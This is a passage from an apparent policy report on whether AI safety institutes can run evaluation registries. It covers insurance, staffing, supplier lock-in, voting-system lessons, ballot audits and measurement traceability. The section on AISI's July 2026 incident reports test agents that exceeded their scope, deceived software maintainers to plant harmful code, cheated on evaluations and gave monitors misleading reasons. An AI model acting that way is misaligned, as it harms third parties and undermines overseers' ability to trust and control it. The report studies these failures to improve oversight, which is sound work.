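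Such amounts suit occasional mistakes, but a stolen registry key puts every entry in doubt at once, so hundreds of relying parties might claim. Insurers find this kind of risk difficult because they normally rely on most of their customers not claiming in the same year. They would also want to know how many companies relied on the registry, but if anyone could consult it, its operator might not know. An insurer that covered both the registry and the companies using it could pay twice for one theft.

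Insurance policies also have gaps. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. A foreign intelligence service would be among the more capable attackers of an AI registry, particularly one that several governments used.

British government departments generally pay for losses out of public money instead of buying commercial insurance. If AISI ran the registry, a large claim could therefore take money from its research. AISI's annual budget is less than the amount BMP lost in the Brazilian theft. Parliament could provide more money after a disaster, but relying parties would have no guarantee of it.

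Another model is the UK's land registry, which guarantees most titles to land in England and Wales. It compensates people who lose money through mistakes in the register, including some caused by forgery, without requiring proof that its staff were careless. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A registry of AI evaluations could similarly compensate people for losses from forged entries, up to a limit on each claim, and fund this by charging for each entry. It should not guarantee that the models are safe, because the science of evaluation cannot yet support that. The charges would take years to build a useful fund, so a government would have to cover the early losses, whichever body held the key.

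## Whether evaluators can staff and secure a running service

Insurance and guarantee funds pay for a failure after it happens, but the people who run the service have to prevent failures or end them quickly. AI evaluators mostly employ researchers, who are good at designing tests and interpreting results. A signing service or registry would need people who do different work.

### Research teams and operations teams

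A research team works towards a result. It can choose its questions, change its methods halfway through and stop when the paper is finished. An operations team keeps one system working for people it has never met, and on its best days nothing happens. The jobs differ in five main ways:

- Round-the-clock cover: A 37-hour working week covers 22% of the hours in a week, so a fault that strikes at random has nearly a four in five chance of striking when the office is closed. A registry that failed at 5.30 on a Friday evening would be down for 63.5 hours if nobody looked until nine on Monday.
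- Change control: An operator tries each change on a copy of the system, gets a second person to approve it and prepares a way to undo it. Researchers often change their code as soon as they have a better idea, which is fine for an experiment but dangerous on a live registry.
- Incident response: Staff need to know beforehand who can declare an emergency, who can switch things off and whom to tell. They also need to practise.
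- Key custody: Somebody has to guard the signing key, record each use of it and replace it on schedule. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, holds a ceremony about four times a year to use the master key of the internet's naming system. Key holders travel to a secure site to unlock the equipment while cameras record them. In February 2020 ICANN had to postpone a ceremony because a safe would not open.
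- Long-term maintenance: Someone has to keep the software, the old keys and the instructions usable long after the authors of an evaluation have moved on to other work.

### The minimum staff for a signing service

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A British civil servant works about 37 hours a week. Five weeks of holiday, eight public holidays, a week of illness and two weeks of training leave about 42.4 working weeks, or roughly 1,570 hours, so one desk needs 5.6 people. Three half-hour handovers a day raise this to 5.9. If nobody should ever be alone with the controls, the service needs two desks and about 12 people.

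Internet companies often avoid this expense by having engineers on call, so that an automatic alarm wakes someone at night. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google's engineers, puts the minimum for a team in one place at eight, because each week needs a main engineer and a reserve, and nobody should be on call for more than one week in four.

The table adds rough estimates for the other jobs.

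| Role | Engineers on call | Two desks staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Duty rota | 8 | 12 |
| Software development and maintenance | Done by the duty engineers | 3 |
| Security lead | 1 | 1 |
| Records and enquiries | 1 | 1 |
| Service manager | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 18 |

Both designs also need key holders, perhaps five, who can have other jobs and should mostly work for other organisations.

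The on-call design is probably enough. An evaluator can usually wait until Monday for a new signature, and an outage does not stop anyone from checking old ones. The night rota exists mainly to warn people if someone has stolen the key, because that warning cannot wait. If other bodies kept copies of the registry, insurers could still look up models during an outage.

A team of eleven, at an assumed full cost of £120,000 each, would cost AISI about £1.3 million a year, or 2% of its £66 million budget. Hiring them would be harder than funding them, because they would equal about a tenth of AISI's technical staff. Funding would be the bigger problem for the American centre, where the same team, at an assumed $250,000 each, would cost $2.75 million, more than a quarter of its $10 million budget.

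### Pay, turnover and the supply of engineers

AISI has shown that it can recruit quickly. In June 2023 its parent department employed one AI researcher, and by May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers (AISI 2024). It now has more than 100 technical staff. It did this while paying less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. In the United States, most career federal salaries are capped just below $200,000.

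Many people seem to join AISI for a limited time. Milton describes technical staff from American AI developers coming to serve "a tour of duty" and then supporting British start-ups. This spreads knowledge, but a registry with five-year-old records needs somebody who remembers how it worked five years ago. AISI's leadership has also changed, from Adam Beaumont as director in December 2025 to de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors in November 2026. Neither AISI nor the American centre appears to publish its staff turnover, and the American centre does not appear to publish a headcount either.

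AISI's staff already have plenty to do. In October 2026, AISI took on a key role in the prime minister's commitment to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and think AISI should avoid becoming a research funder. But Milton's plan for a verification team includes early grant rounds, so even people who want AISI to do more disagree about what it can take on.

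The specialist field is tiny. Milton estimates that the world has about 15 full-time verification engineers and fewer than three research projects with more than five full-time staff. He has a commercial interest in stressing how empty the field is, but even if the true numbers are three times higher, an 11-person service would be large by the field's standards.

However, most of the 11 would not need to be verification specialists. Companies that issue web certificates have run signing services for decades, and their engineers could run a registry. The enclave software is less settled and would need the rarer skills. This favours giving the routine parts of the service to an organisation that already does similar work.

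### A public database that outgrew its staff

NIST, the American centre's parent, runs a public service whose workload outgrew its staff. The National Vulnerability Database takes newly reported software flaws from a separate public list, and NIST has no control over how many arrive. NIST's analysts then add details such as each flaw's severity score, its type and the products affected. Companies around the world use these details to decide which flaws to fix first.

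NIST's analysis of reported software flaws nearly stopped in February 2024. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. According to the security firm VulnCheck, about 93% of the flaws added over the next three months had no analysis. NIST hired a contractor in May and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September. VulnCheck counted more than 18,000 unanalysed flaws that month, and in November NIST admitted that its estimate had been optimistic. By March 2025 NIST was analysing flaws as fast as before the slowdown, but submissions had risen 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing.

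In 2025 NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 48,000 new ones arrived. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and to flaws in software the federal government uses and in other critical software. It moved the older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled".

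More staff and better productivity did not solve the problem, and NIST eventually cut back what it promised. Users who had relied on complete coverage had to look elsewhere, such as to the data that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had begun publishing in May 2024.

An AI registry would be less exposed to NIST's difficulty if it only recorded what evaluators submitted, because software can check a signature and add an entry in moments. It would face that difficulty if its staff had to read each report or settle disputes by hand. A political decision could also make demand jump. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration was considering mandatory government reviews of all new AI models when the American centre began its new voluntary evaluations in 2026.

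### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's own test environment is the best available evidence of how an AI evaluator handles running a risky system. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked on virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems. AISI deliberately gave them internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

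Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents used the internet to act against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems.

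On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the harmful code on GitHub. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day it cut off every user's access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

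AISI then told GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It also got in touch with other affected parties. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It found no real-world harm, partly because a maintainer of the software project refused the code and a member of the public who suspected something was wrong opened a file in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

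The response was fast, but the activity began on a Saturday and was not detected until the following Tuesday. The traffic that triggered the alert may have started later than Saturday. AISI had general monitoring of its network but nothing built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

Several of the other causes were also operational. AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. It had not told the agents what they must not do online. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved, although it already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its researchers therefore had good reason to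 expect models to break the rules, but AISI had not yet tightened the network controls.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that before resuming them it would restrict internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and rethink the design of the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on these changes with support from the NCSC. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced that it had made the changes and could resume most evaluations, and described this as the first phase of the work. It had not stopped all testing, since on 28 September it published results on how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated attacks.

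Reuters reported that Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" after incidents of its own and had resumed them by 31 August. AISI took about a month longer. It may have had riskier tests to make safe, or fewer engineers to do the work.

In August AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that the two were still settling its scope. No review appears to have come out by early December. METR published its investigation of OpenAI's incident on 26 August, four weeks after its team first visited the company, so such a review need not take long. For now, the detailed public accounts come from AISI, which ran the test, and from the developers whose models misbehaved.

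### What operating cost AISI and what it taught

Two experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* judged AISI differently. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, said of this and similar incidents, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and supported its decision to go public. But he also thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start, so the two agree on the main operational failure. Hobbhahn is not entirely independent of AISI, because Apollo uses its Inspect software.

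The incident took up staff time at an institute that is valued for its speed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model in April, six days after the company announced it. In August and September, several teams were repairing the test environment while developers kept releasing models. If the same engineers had also been running a registry, they would have had to split their time between the repairs and serving insurers and regulators.

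Private evaluators have had trouble with security too. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models, told it on 29 July about an incident in a hacking exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had accidentally given a fictional company in a test environment a name that matched a real internet domain. A researcher can easily make that mistake, and a routine check by a second person might have caught it.

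METR (2026) disclosed two attacks by outsiders. In March, thieves stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. The stolen key could not sign anything, so METR had no records to re-check.

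AISI did learn a good deal. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The lesson for evaluators is that a model's belief that it is in a simulation does not excuse its behaviour, and that its stated reasons may mislead whoever is monitoring it.

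AISI was well placed to do this work because it had the original environment and all the records, but it is less clear that it had to be the operator. Anthropic did a parallel assessment from the transcripts of the nine runs, although it had the advantage of having built the model. METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic in March also suggests that an assessor need not be the operator. An outside assessor with full records and permission to rebuild the test could probably have reached much the same findings about the model.

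Outsiders would have found it harder to see how AISI's own routines failed, such as the risk judgement that nobody updated in time. They know about it because AISI chose to publish it. To learn as much about another operator, an assessor would need the right to see its incident records.

AISI mostly learned how to contain dangerous agents, which it has to do for its own tests whether or not it runs a service for others. Little of this applies to guarding a signing key or answering an alarm outside working hours. The exception is the habit of revisiting old decisions when conditions change, which any operator needs. An institute that took on a registry could at least give it separate engineers and a separate budget, so that a laboratory accident would not leave the registry without staff.

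## Dependence on suppliers, and the evidence from voting systems

An AI institute that cannot hire enough engineers will probably buy or borrow much of its infrastructure, and may later struggle to replace it. Lock-in is dependence on a supplier or tool that would cost too much, or take too long, to replace. It has four main sources:

- Proprietary formats: If only one company's software can read the logs or attestations, an evaluator that leaves the company loses the use of its old records.
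- Trained staff: Engineers who know one system well need months to learn another, and the supplier may employ the only people who fully understand it.
- Certified hardware: Official approval usually covers a particular machine running a particular version of the software. A replacement has to go through the approval process again.
- Comparable results: A score depends partly on how the tool puts the questions and marks the answers. After changing tools, an evaluator may not know whether a new model is better than last year's or the new tool is just easier.

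Free software can also lock an evaluator in. Published code lets others read the formats, but an evaluator that switches to different software still has to retrain its staff and convert its old scores.

### Substitutes for each layer of AI infrastructure

The AI chip is the hardest part to replace. Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms covers enclaves from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia, and treats Nvidia's as the most relevant because it is on the AI chip. The 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic, the double-blind pilot on Google's cloud and Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1 all used Nvidia chips. Ordinary processors offer more choice, since both Intel's and AMD's can isolate a whole virtual machine.

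Google and Microsoft rent out enclaves with Nvidia chips, as do smaller firms such as Tinfoil. An evaluator that had a dispute with one cloud company could move to another, but it would still depend on Nvidia, and the developer would have to agree to the move. Developers have been slow to offer enclaves themselves. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) checked the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. None of their ordinary model services gave customers an attestation of what had run, which Ansari attributes to product decisions rather than missing technology.

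Each chip maker's attestations also need their own checking software. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body, has asked the UK government to support research into attestation reports that work across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia hardware. It was responding to *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), the government's call for information for a research programme that includes AISI. The government asked respondents to name their key dependencies, such as chips, firmware and supply chains, so it is at least aware of the problem.

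OpenMined's PySyft, the program that coordinated both double-blind tests, appears to have no established rival. Attestable Audits describes a prototype that works without PySyft, but the prototype is not a service. Anyone can copy PySyft's code, so OpenMined could not withdraw it, though a successor would need time to learn how to maintain it.

Inspect has more competition. Singapore's institute has its own platform, Moonshot, and the research group EleutherAI maintains a widely used open-source test harness. Apollo Research's move to Inspect suggests that a capable evaluator can change its test software within months.

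| Layer | Substitutes in late 2026 | Main obstacle to switching |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by ordinary processors | Two main makers for data centres, Intel and AMD | Different report formats |
| Attestation by AI chips | No established alternative to Nvidia | Hardware |
| Cloud enclaves with AI chips | Google, Microsoft and some smaller firms | The developer's consent; shared reliance on Nvidia |
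| Software for double-blind tests | Research prototypes | Staff who know PySyft |
| Test software | Several open-source tools, including Moonshot and EleutherAI's | Comparability with old results |

### Shared blind spots in an open tool

A scoring error in Inspect would affect everyone who used it. AISI, METR and Apollo could then run the same test and get the same wrong score, and readers would probably take the agreement as confirmation. Each evaluator would have a reason to stay with Inspect because the others used it, though no contract or fee would keep it there.

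A second tool helps only if its developers have not made the same mistake, and in voting software they sometimes have. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues found a serious weakness in one supplier's method of shuffling encrypted votes, then found that the problem was fairly widespread in other programs that did the same job.

Evaluators could guard against this by running a small share of their tests on a second tool each year and publishing the differences. Those results would also help them compare old scores with new ones if they had to switch tools.

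### Who owns and runs the voting machines

Election bodies have faced these problems for longer than AI evaluators have, and they have tried several kinds of ownership.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court owns the country's voting machines, writes their software and hires companies to manufacture them, so it can change manufacturers without changing the system. But the court also judges election disputes. In June 2023 it barred the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, from office for eight years for falsely claiming that the machines were vulnerable to hacking and fraud (NSW Electoral Commission, *Technology assisted voting*, 2023). Whatever the merits of the ruling, the court was judging claims about its own system. It had no paper record of individual votes to show doubters, because in 2018 Brazil's Supreme Court had blocked a law requiring one.

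India's Election Commission buys its voting machines from two state-owned companies, so it always has a second supplier. It has never published the machines' code. In 2010 a team including Hari Prasad and Alex Halderman obtained a machine from an anonymous source and showed that someone with physical access could change the results. Police arrested Prasad over the missing machine. In 2013 the Supreme Court called for a paper trail, and officials now compare the paper slips with the electronic count at five polling stations in each state assembly constituency.

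The Swiss canton of Geneva built its own internet voting system and first used it in a binding vote in 2003. Several other cantons later adopted it. In November 2018 Geneva announced that it would give the system up because it could not pay for further development alone, and it withdrew it in June 2019. This left the other cantons stranded, even though their supplier was a public body with no commercial interest in abandoning them. The national postal service, Swiss Post, withdrew its rival system a few weeks later, so Switzerland had no internet voting until 2023.

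New South Wales introduced its iVote system in 2011, mainly to let blind people vote in secret, and relied on the Spanish company Scytl as its core supplier from 2014. Le Guay, in *NSW’s iVote no more…for now*, counts A$12.9 million in iVote contracts after that date.

For the council elections of December 2021, the NSW Electoral Commission expected 218,000 people to use iVote, but 652,983 did. A technical error delayed the login details of people who had applied late, and many could not vote online before the polls closed. The commission identified three councils where the missing votes might have changed the result and asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on them. The court declared the elections void, and the commission held them again in July 2022. The commission deserves some credit for taking its own results to court, although thousands of voters already knew something had gone wrong.

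The commission's dependence on a few specialists made recovery harder. According to iTnews' *NSW shelves iVote system until 'extensive reconfiguration' can occur*, the commission had money for only a small team with no backup, and could not offer iVote at by-elections while preparing it for the 2023 state election. In March 2022 it dropped iVote for that election too. It had planned a replacement for blind and low-vision voters by 2027, but the government turned down three funding proposals, as InnovationAus' *Budget crunch sinks NSW digital voting revival* reports. In 2023, 830 of these voters used a telephone service that required them to tell an operator how they wanted to vote.

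The United States separates certifying voting machines from running them. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission to oversee work on voting standards, as NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* explains. The commission accredits private laboratories and certifies machines that pass their tests. Manufacturers pay the laboratories, and states and counties buy and run the machines.

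This arrangement keeps the commission from reviewing its own work but makes it dependent on the laboratories. In 2006 it declined to accredit Ciber, which had tested much of the country's voting software, because Ciber could not show that it had carried out all the required tests. The public found out in January 2007. Later that year, university researchers working for California found serious flaws in machines that had passed national testing. Certification also contributes to lock-in, because a manufacturer may need new approval to change its software and a new competitor has to pay for testing before it can sell anything. Three manufacturers have long supplied most of the American market.

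| System | Cost | Failure | Remedy | Who could inspect the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | About R$800 million for up to 180,000 machines in 2020 | In a 2012 test, researchers worked out the order in which people had voted | Software fixes and more public tests | Parties, universities and other approved bodies, under the court's rules |
| India | About 32 billion rupees for paper-trail printers in 2017 | Researchers altered results on a machine in 2010 | Paper trail, with a small sample checked | Not open to the public |
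| Geneva | More than the canton would pay alone | The canton withdrew the system in 2019 | Some cantons later used Swiss Post's new system | Anyone, for the published parts |
| New South Wales | A$8.1 million in 2019 | Three void elections in 2021 | Fresh elections; iVote withdrawn | Approved reviewers and hired consultants |
| United States | More than $3 billion in federal grants to states under the 2002 Act | Poor laboratory records; flaws in approved machines | Stricter accreditation; state reviews; paper ballots | Laboratories and some states' experts |

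The iVote cost comes from the iTnews article *NSW sees need for a 'PEXA' for election tech nationally*. The sums cover different things, so comparing them does not show which arrangement is cheapest.

None of the five arrangements removed dependence. Public ownership replaced dependence on a company with dependence on a budget. The American commission avoided operating voting machines, but this did not make the machines easier for counties to replace.

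### The flaws in Swiss Post's code

Switzerland offers the best evidence on whether it matters who can read a supplier's code. Swiss Post had developed a new internet voting system with Scytl and, as Swiss law required, published the source code on 7 February 2019, after the code had been certified. It also invited outsiders to attack the system, and more than 3,000 signed up, according to IPC's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019).

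Haines and colleagues found the most serious problems by reading the code. In Swiss Post's system, several servers take turns shuffling and re-encrypting the votes so that nobody can connect a vote to a voter. Each server also produces a mathematical proof that it has not changed any votes. The researchers found several ways to make a false proof that would pass the checks:

- Shuffling: The proof is only reliable if nobody knows a certain hidden relationship between some public numbers. The system provided no evidence of how those numbers had been chosen, so a dishonest server could have picked them itself, replaced some votes and still produced a valid-looking proof.
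- Decryption: The software should have fixed the whole statement it was proving before it calculated the proof. It left part of the statement out, so a cheat could adjust that part afterwards to fit. This made it possible to turn valid votes into nonsense.
- The voter's own check: Voters compared codes on their screens with codes they had received by post. Because of a similar mistake, a corrupted computer could submit a nonsense vote and still display the right codes.

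Officials might have become suspicious if many votes decrypted to nonsense, but a server that replaced votes with other valid ones would have left no such clue. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (March 2019) stressed that the first flaw did not let anyone break into the system. That was true but only partly reassuring, because the proofs were also meant to protect voters from dishonest insiders.

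One of the flaws also affected the older version that four cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that version before the vote of 19 May. Another flaw affected a system used in a New South Wales state election. Two governments had therefore bought flawed software from the same supplier, and only one had a law that made the code public.

Previous audits had missed the problems, and CyberScoop reported that Sarah Jamie Lewis, one of the researchers, publicly asked why. One possible reason is that there were fewer auditors than researchers, and they had less freedom. Swiss Post's terms of access also restricted researchers, requiring them to wait 45 days before publishing a vulnerability. Haines and colleagues avoided those terms by using a copy of the code circulating online, then agreed on a publication schedule with Swiss Post and the Chancellery.

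New South Wales allowed much less scrutiny. Before its 2019 election, people could see the iVote code only if they signed a five-year non-disclosure agreement, according to ICT Career's *NSW to open vote code*. The government later relaxed its approach but rejected a proposal for an independent panel that could publicly recommend against using iVote. iTnews' *NSW iVote source code to be opened for review* describes later terms that required approved reviewers to report their findings to Scytl.

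Switzerland tightened its rules from July 2022:

- Examiners: The federal government now hires independent experts to examine the cryptography, the software, the operator's infrastructure and its defences against intruders (Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting (VEleS)* (2022)).
- Publication: Cantons must ensure the release of the source code, evidence that the working program was built from it, and instructions that let experts run the system on their own computers. This is in Article 11 of the same Swiss Federal Chancellery ordinance.
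- Rewards: The supplier has to pay outsiders who find bugs, under a scheme described in the Swiss government's *Federal government launches examination of new e-voting system*.

The first examination under this approach ended in February 2022 and found that the system had improved significantly since 2019, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-voting*. The cantons supported the changes but warned of high development costs, which few of them would share (Swiss government's *New legal basis for e-voting trials to be finalised by mid-2022*).

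An AI institute could copy the Swiss rules whether it ran the infrastructure or only assessed it. Inspect's code is already public, so the main change there would be to have an outside body hire the examiners.

### Software independence

Even a well-examined program can contain errors, so some election experts want results that do not depend on the software being right. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed that an undetected software fault must not be able to change the outcome undetectably. A system fails this test if an attacker who secretly replaced all of its software could change the winner without any risk of discovery.

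Paper ballots counted by a scanner pass the test because officials can recount them by hand, but a touchscreen machine that keeps only an electronic record fails it.

Rivest (2008), in a later paper with the same title, distinguishes between strong and weak software independence. Both let officials detect an error in the result, but only the strong kind lets them correct it, usually from paper records. With the weak kind they have to hold the election again, as the cryptographers' association did in 2025 after losing part of a key.

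Rivest also considers three common substitutes for software independence and finds them all inadequate:

- Testing machines during the election: Malicious software might recognise the test and behave well until it is over.
- Confirming that the machine runs certified software: This shows that it is the right version, but the right version may contain errors. Attestation has the same limit in AI evaluation.
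- Running systems from different suppliers side by side: Rivest thinks this would be difficult to arrange and probably would not solve the problem, since both systems would still depend on their software.

The last objection matters for AI institutes that hope to solve their problems by hiring a second supplier. A second supplier protects them well against losing the service, but less well against a wrong result.

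### A worked audit

A risk-limiting audit checks paper ballots by hand until there is enough evidence that the reported winner really won. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Suppose candidate A reportedly beat candidate B by 55% to 45%, a margin of 10 points, and officials choose a risk limit of 5%. One standard method works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 1.
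2. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for A, multiply the score by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1. If it is for B, multiply the score by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9.
3. Stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05.
4. Otherwise draw another ballot. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, count them all.

If the reported result is right, about 330 of the first 600 ballots will be for A and 270 for B. The score will then be 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, which is just enough to stop. If the race was really a tie, a split of 300 each would leave the score at about 0.05.

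The 5% limit holds because, in a tied race, a ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or by 0.9. The score therefore does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If A lost, the chance is lower still.

*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) gives a formula for the average number of ballots: 2 × ln(1/risk limit) ÷ margin². Here the average is 2 × 3.00 ÷ 0.01, or about 600. Halving the margin to five points raises it to about 2,400. The total number of votes makes little difference in a large election. Officials who want a 90% chance of finishing with their first sample should draw two to four times the average number of ballots.

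India's check of five polling stations per constituency does not adapt in this way. If 10 machines out of 200 were miscounting, a random sample of five would miss all of them about 77% of the time.

The audit is also only as reliable as the paper ballots. Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots, an audit "might be mere theater".

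### What could serve as a paper ballot for AI

A paper ballot is good evidence because the voter can check it before any software counts it, and because officials then store it where the software can't change it. AI evaluation has two partial equivalents but no exact one.

One is the full set of transcripts, which contain each question and the model's answer. People can re-mark a random sample by hand and compare their marks with the software's. Suppose an evaluator considers a model dangerous if it can complete more than half of a very large set of tasks, and the software reports 55%. The arithmetic is the same as in the election, so marking about 600 transcripts would be enough on average. Many test sets have fewer than 600 tasks, so people could mark them all.

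Transcripts are easier to audit than ballots in one respect, because evaluators can number them and record the software's mark for each one. Election officials often can't do this without endangering ballot secrecy. Detailed records can greatly reduce the work of auditing. For one Californian contest, Stark (2023) estimates that an audit of individual ballots would need to check about 70 ballots, compared with about 26,700 for an audit of whole batches. A registry should therefore require evaluators to keep every answer and its mark as well as the total score.

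But the test software also produces the transcripts, and nobody has checked them the way a voter can check a ballot. If the developer supplied the wrong model, the transcripts would accurately record the wrong test. The developer's servers and the evaluator's software could each make a fingerprint of every exchange as it happened and deposit it with a third party, so that neither side could alter the record later. This would prevent disputes about what the model had said, but it would not expose a swapped model. Someone outside the evaluator also needs access to the transcripts. In the Google pilot, only AVERI had it.

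The other partial equivalent is a stored copy of the model, which another evaluator could retest with different software. This would come closer to strong software independence because it could correct a wrong result as well as reveal it. The developer would have to keep the weights available and show that they were the original ones. Random variation between runs would also make small differences hard to interpret.

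Claims about training need a different record. Ansari describes proposals in which a developer regularly saves the model's state during training, along with a list of the training data used. An inspector then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks that the results match the saved states. These methods still need research.

Records like these would make it less important who ran the test software. If an independent body could mark the transcripts again or repeat the test, an evaluator that operated its own tools would find it harder to hide a mistake, and relying parties would not need to trust it as much. They would still depend on the operator to provide access and keep the service running.

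### Contract terms that reduce lock-in

An institute can do most to avoid lock-in before it signs a contract, when the supplier still wants the business. The voting cases suggest five terms:

- Escrow: The supplier deposits its source code and instructions with a third party, which releases them if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the system. Scytl became insolvent in 2020. Swiss Post bought the rights to its code that year and continued development itself, but a poorer customer might not have been able to. The deposit should meet the Swiss publication standard, with proof that the code produces the working program, because code that nobody can build is of little use.
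- Open formats: The supplier provides all logs, results and attestations in a published format that other software can read. The institute keeps its own copies throughout the contract, since a failing supplier may not be able to export them.
- A second supplier: Another company handles a small share of the real work, perhaps a tenth, so that its staff and equipment are ready to take over. It should use different chips where possible. For AI chips that may mean accepting slower tests on ordinary processors.
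- The right to inspect and publish: Outside researchers can examine the code and publish what they find after a short, fixed delay. The supplier can ask for time to repair a flaw but cannot keep it secret indefinitely.
- Exit tests: Once a year, people who do not work for the supplier rebuild the service from the escrow deposit on another company's machines. They check some old signatures, run a standard test and record how long it all takes.

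These terms cost money, and a small institute may have little bargaining power with Nvidia or Google. Exit tests are probably worth paying for first, because they reveal missing documents, unreadable formats and reliance on particular staff while the supplier is still there to help. If a test shows that rebuilding the service takes six months, and the supplier can leave with three months' notice, the institute needs a longer notice period.

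## What measurement institutes run and what they leave to others

An evaluator that changes its test software needs to know whether the new software gives the same scores as the old. National measurement institutes deal with this problem for mass, time, temperature and other physical quantities. Each institute keeps its country's reference standards, calibrates other organisations' instruments against them, and compares its results with those of institutes abroad. Britain has the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the United States has NIST, and Germany has the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB).

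Measurement institutes usually leave it to accreditation bodies to decide which private laboratories are competent, and to certifiers to decide whether products meet a standard. AI institutes could divide the work the same way, running a small set of reference tests and letting others issue certificates.

### From the kilogram to a shop scale

Since May 2019, governments have defined the kilogram through a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics. A few institutes can turn that definition into an actual mass, using either a very sensitive electrical balance or a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. Their results don't yet agree closely enough, so for now institutes use a consensus value worked out by comparing the experiments.

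Everyone else gets the kilogram through calibration, which means comparing an instrument with a better one and recording the difference and its uncertainty. An unbroken chain of calibrations is called traceability. A typical British chain runs as follows:

| Link | Who is responsible | Typical uncertainty or permitted error at 1 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | General Conference on Weights and Measures, where member states vote | None |
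| National standard | NPL, using the international consensus value | About 0.02 mg |
| Laboratory's reference weight | An accredited calibration laboratory | 1.6 mg |
| Inspector's working weight | The local council's trading standards service | 50 mg |
| Shop scale marked in 5 g steps | The manufacturer when it is new, then the shopkeeper | 2.5 g when new, 5 g in use |

The UK Accreditation Service examines the calibration laboratory, and an approved body examines the scale's design before the manufacturer can sell the scale, but neither weighs anything for the customer. If the scale gives short weight, the council can prosecute the shopkeeper, and nobody holds NPL responsible.

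The permitted error grows about 250,000-fold from top to bottom. NPL can therefore serve the whole country by calibrating a few very accurate weights, and never needs to check a shop scale. This arrangement is attractive for an AI institute with about 100 technical staff and far more AI systems than it could test.

### How institutes check one another

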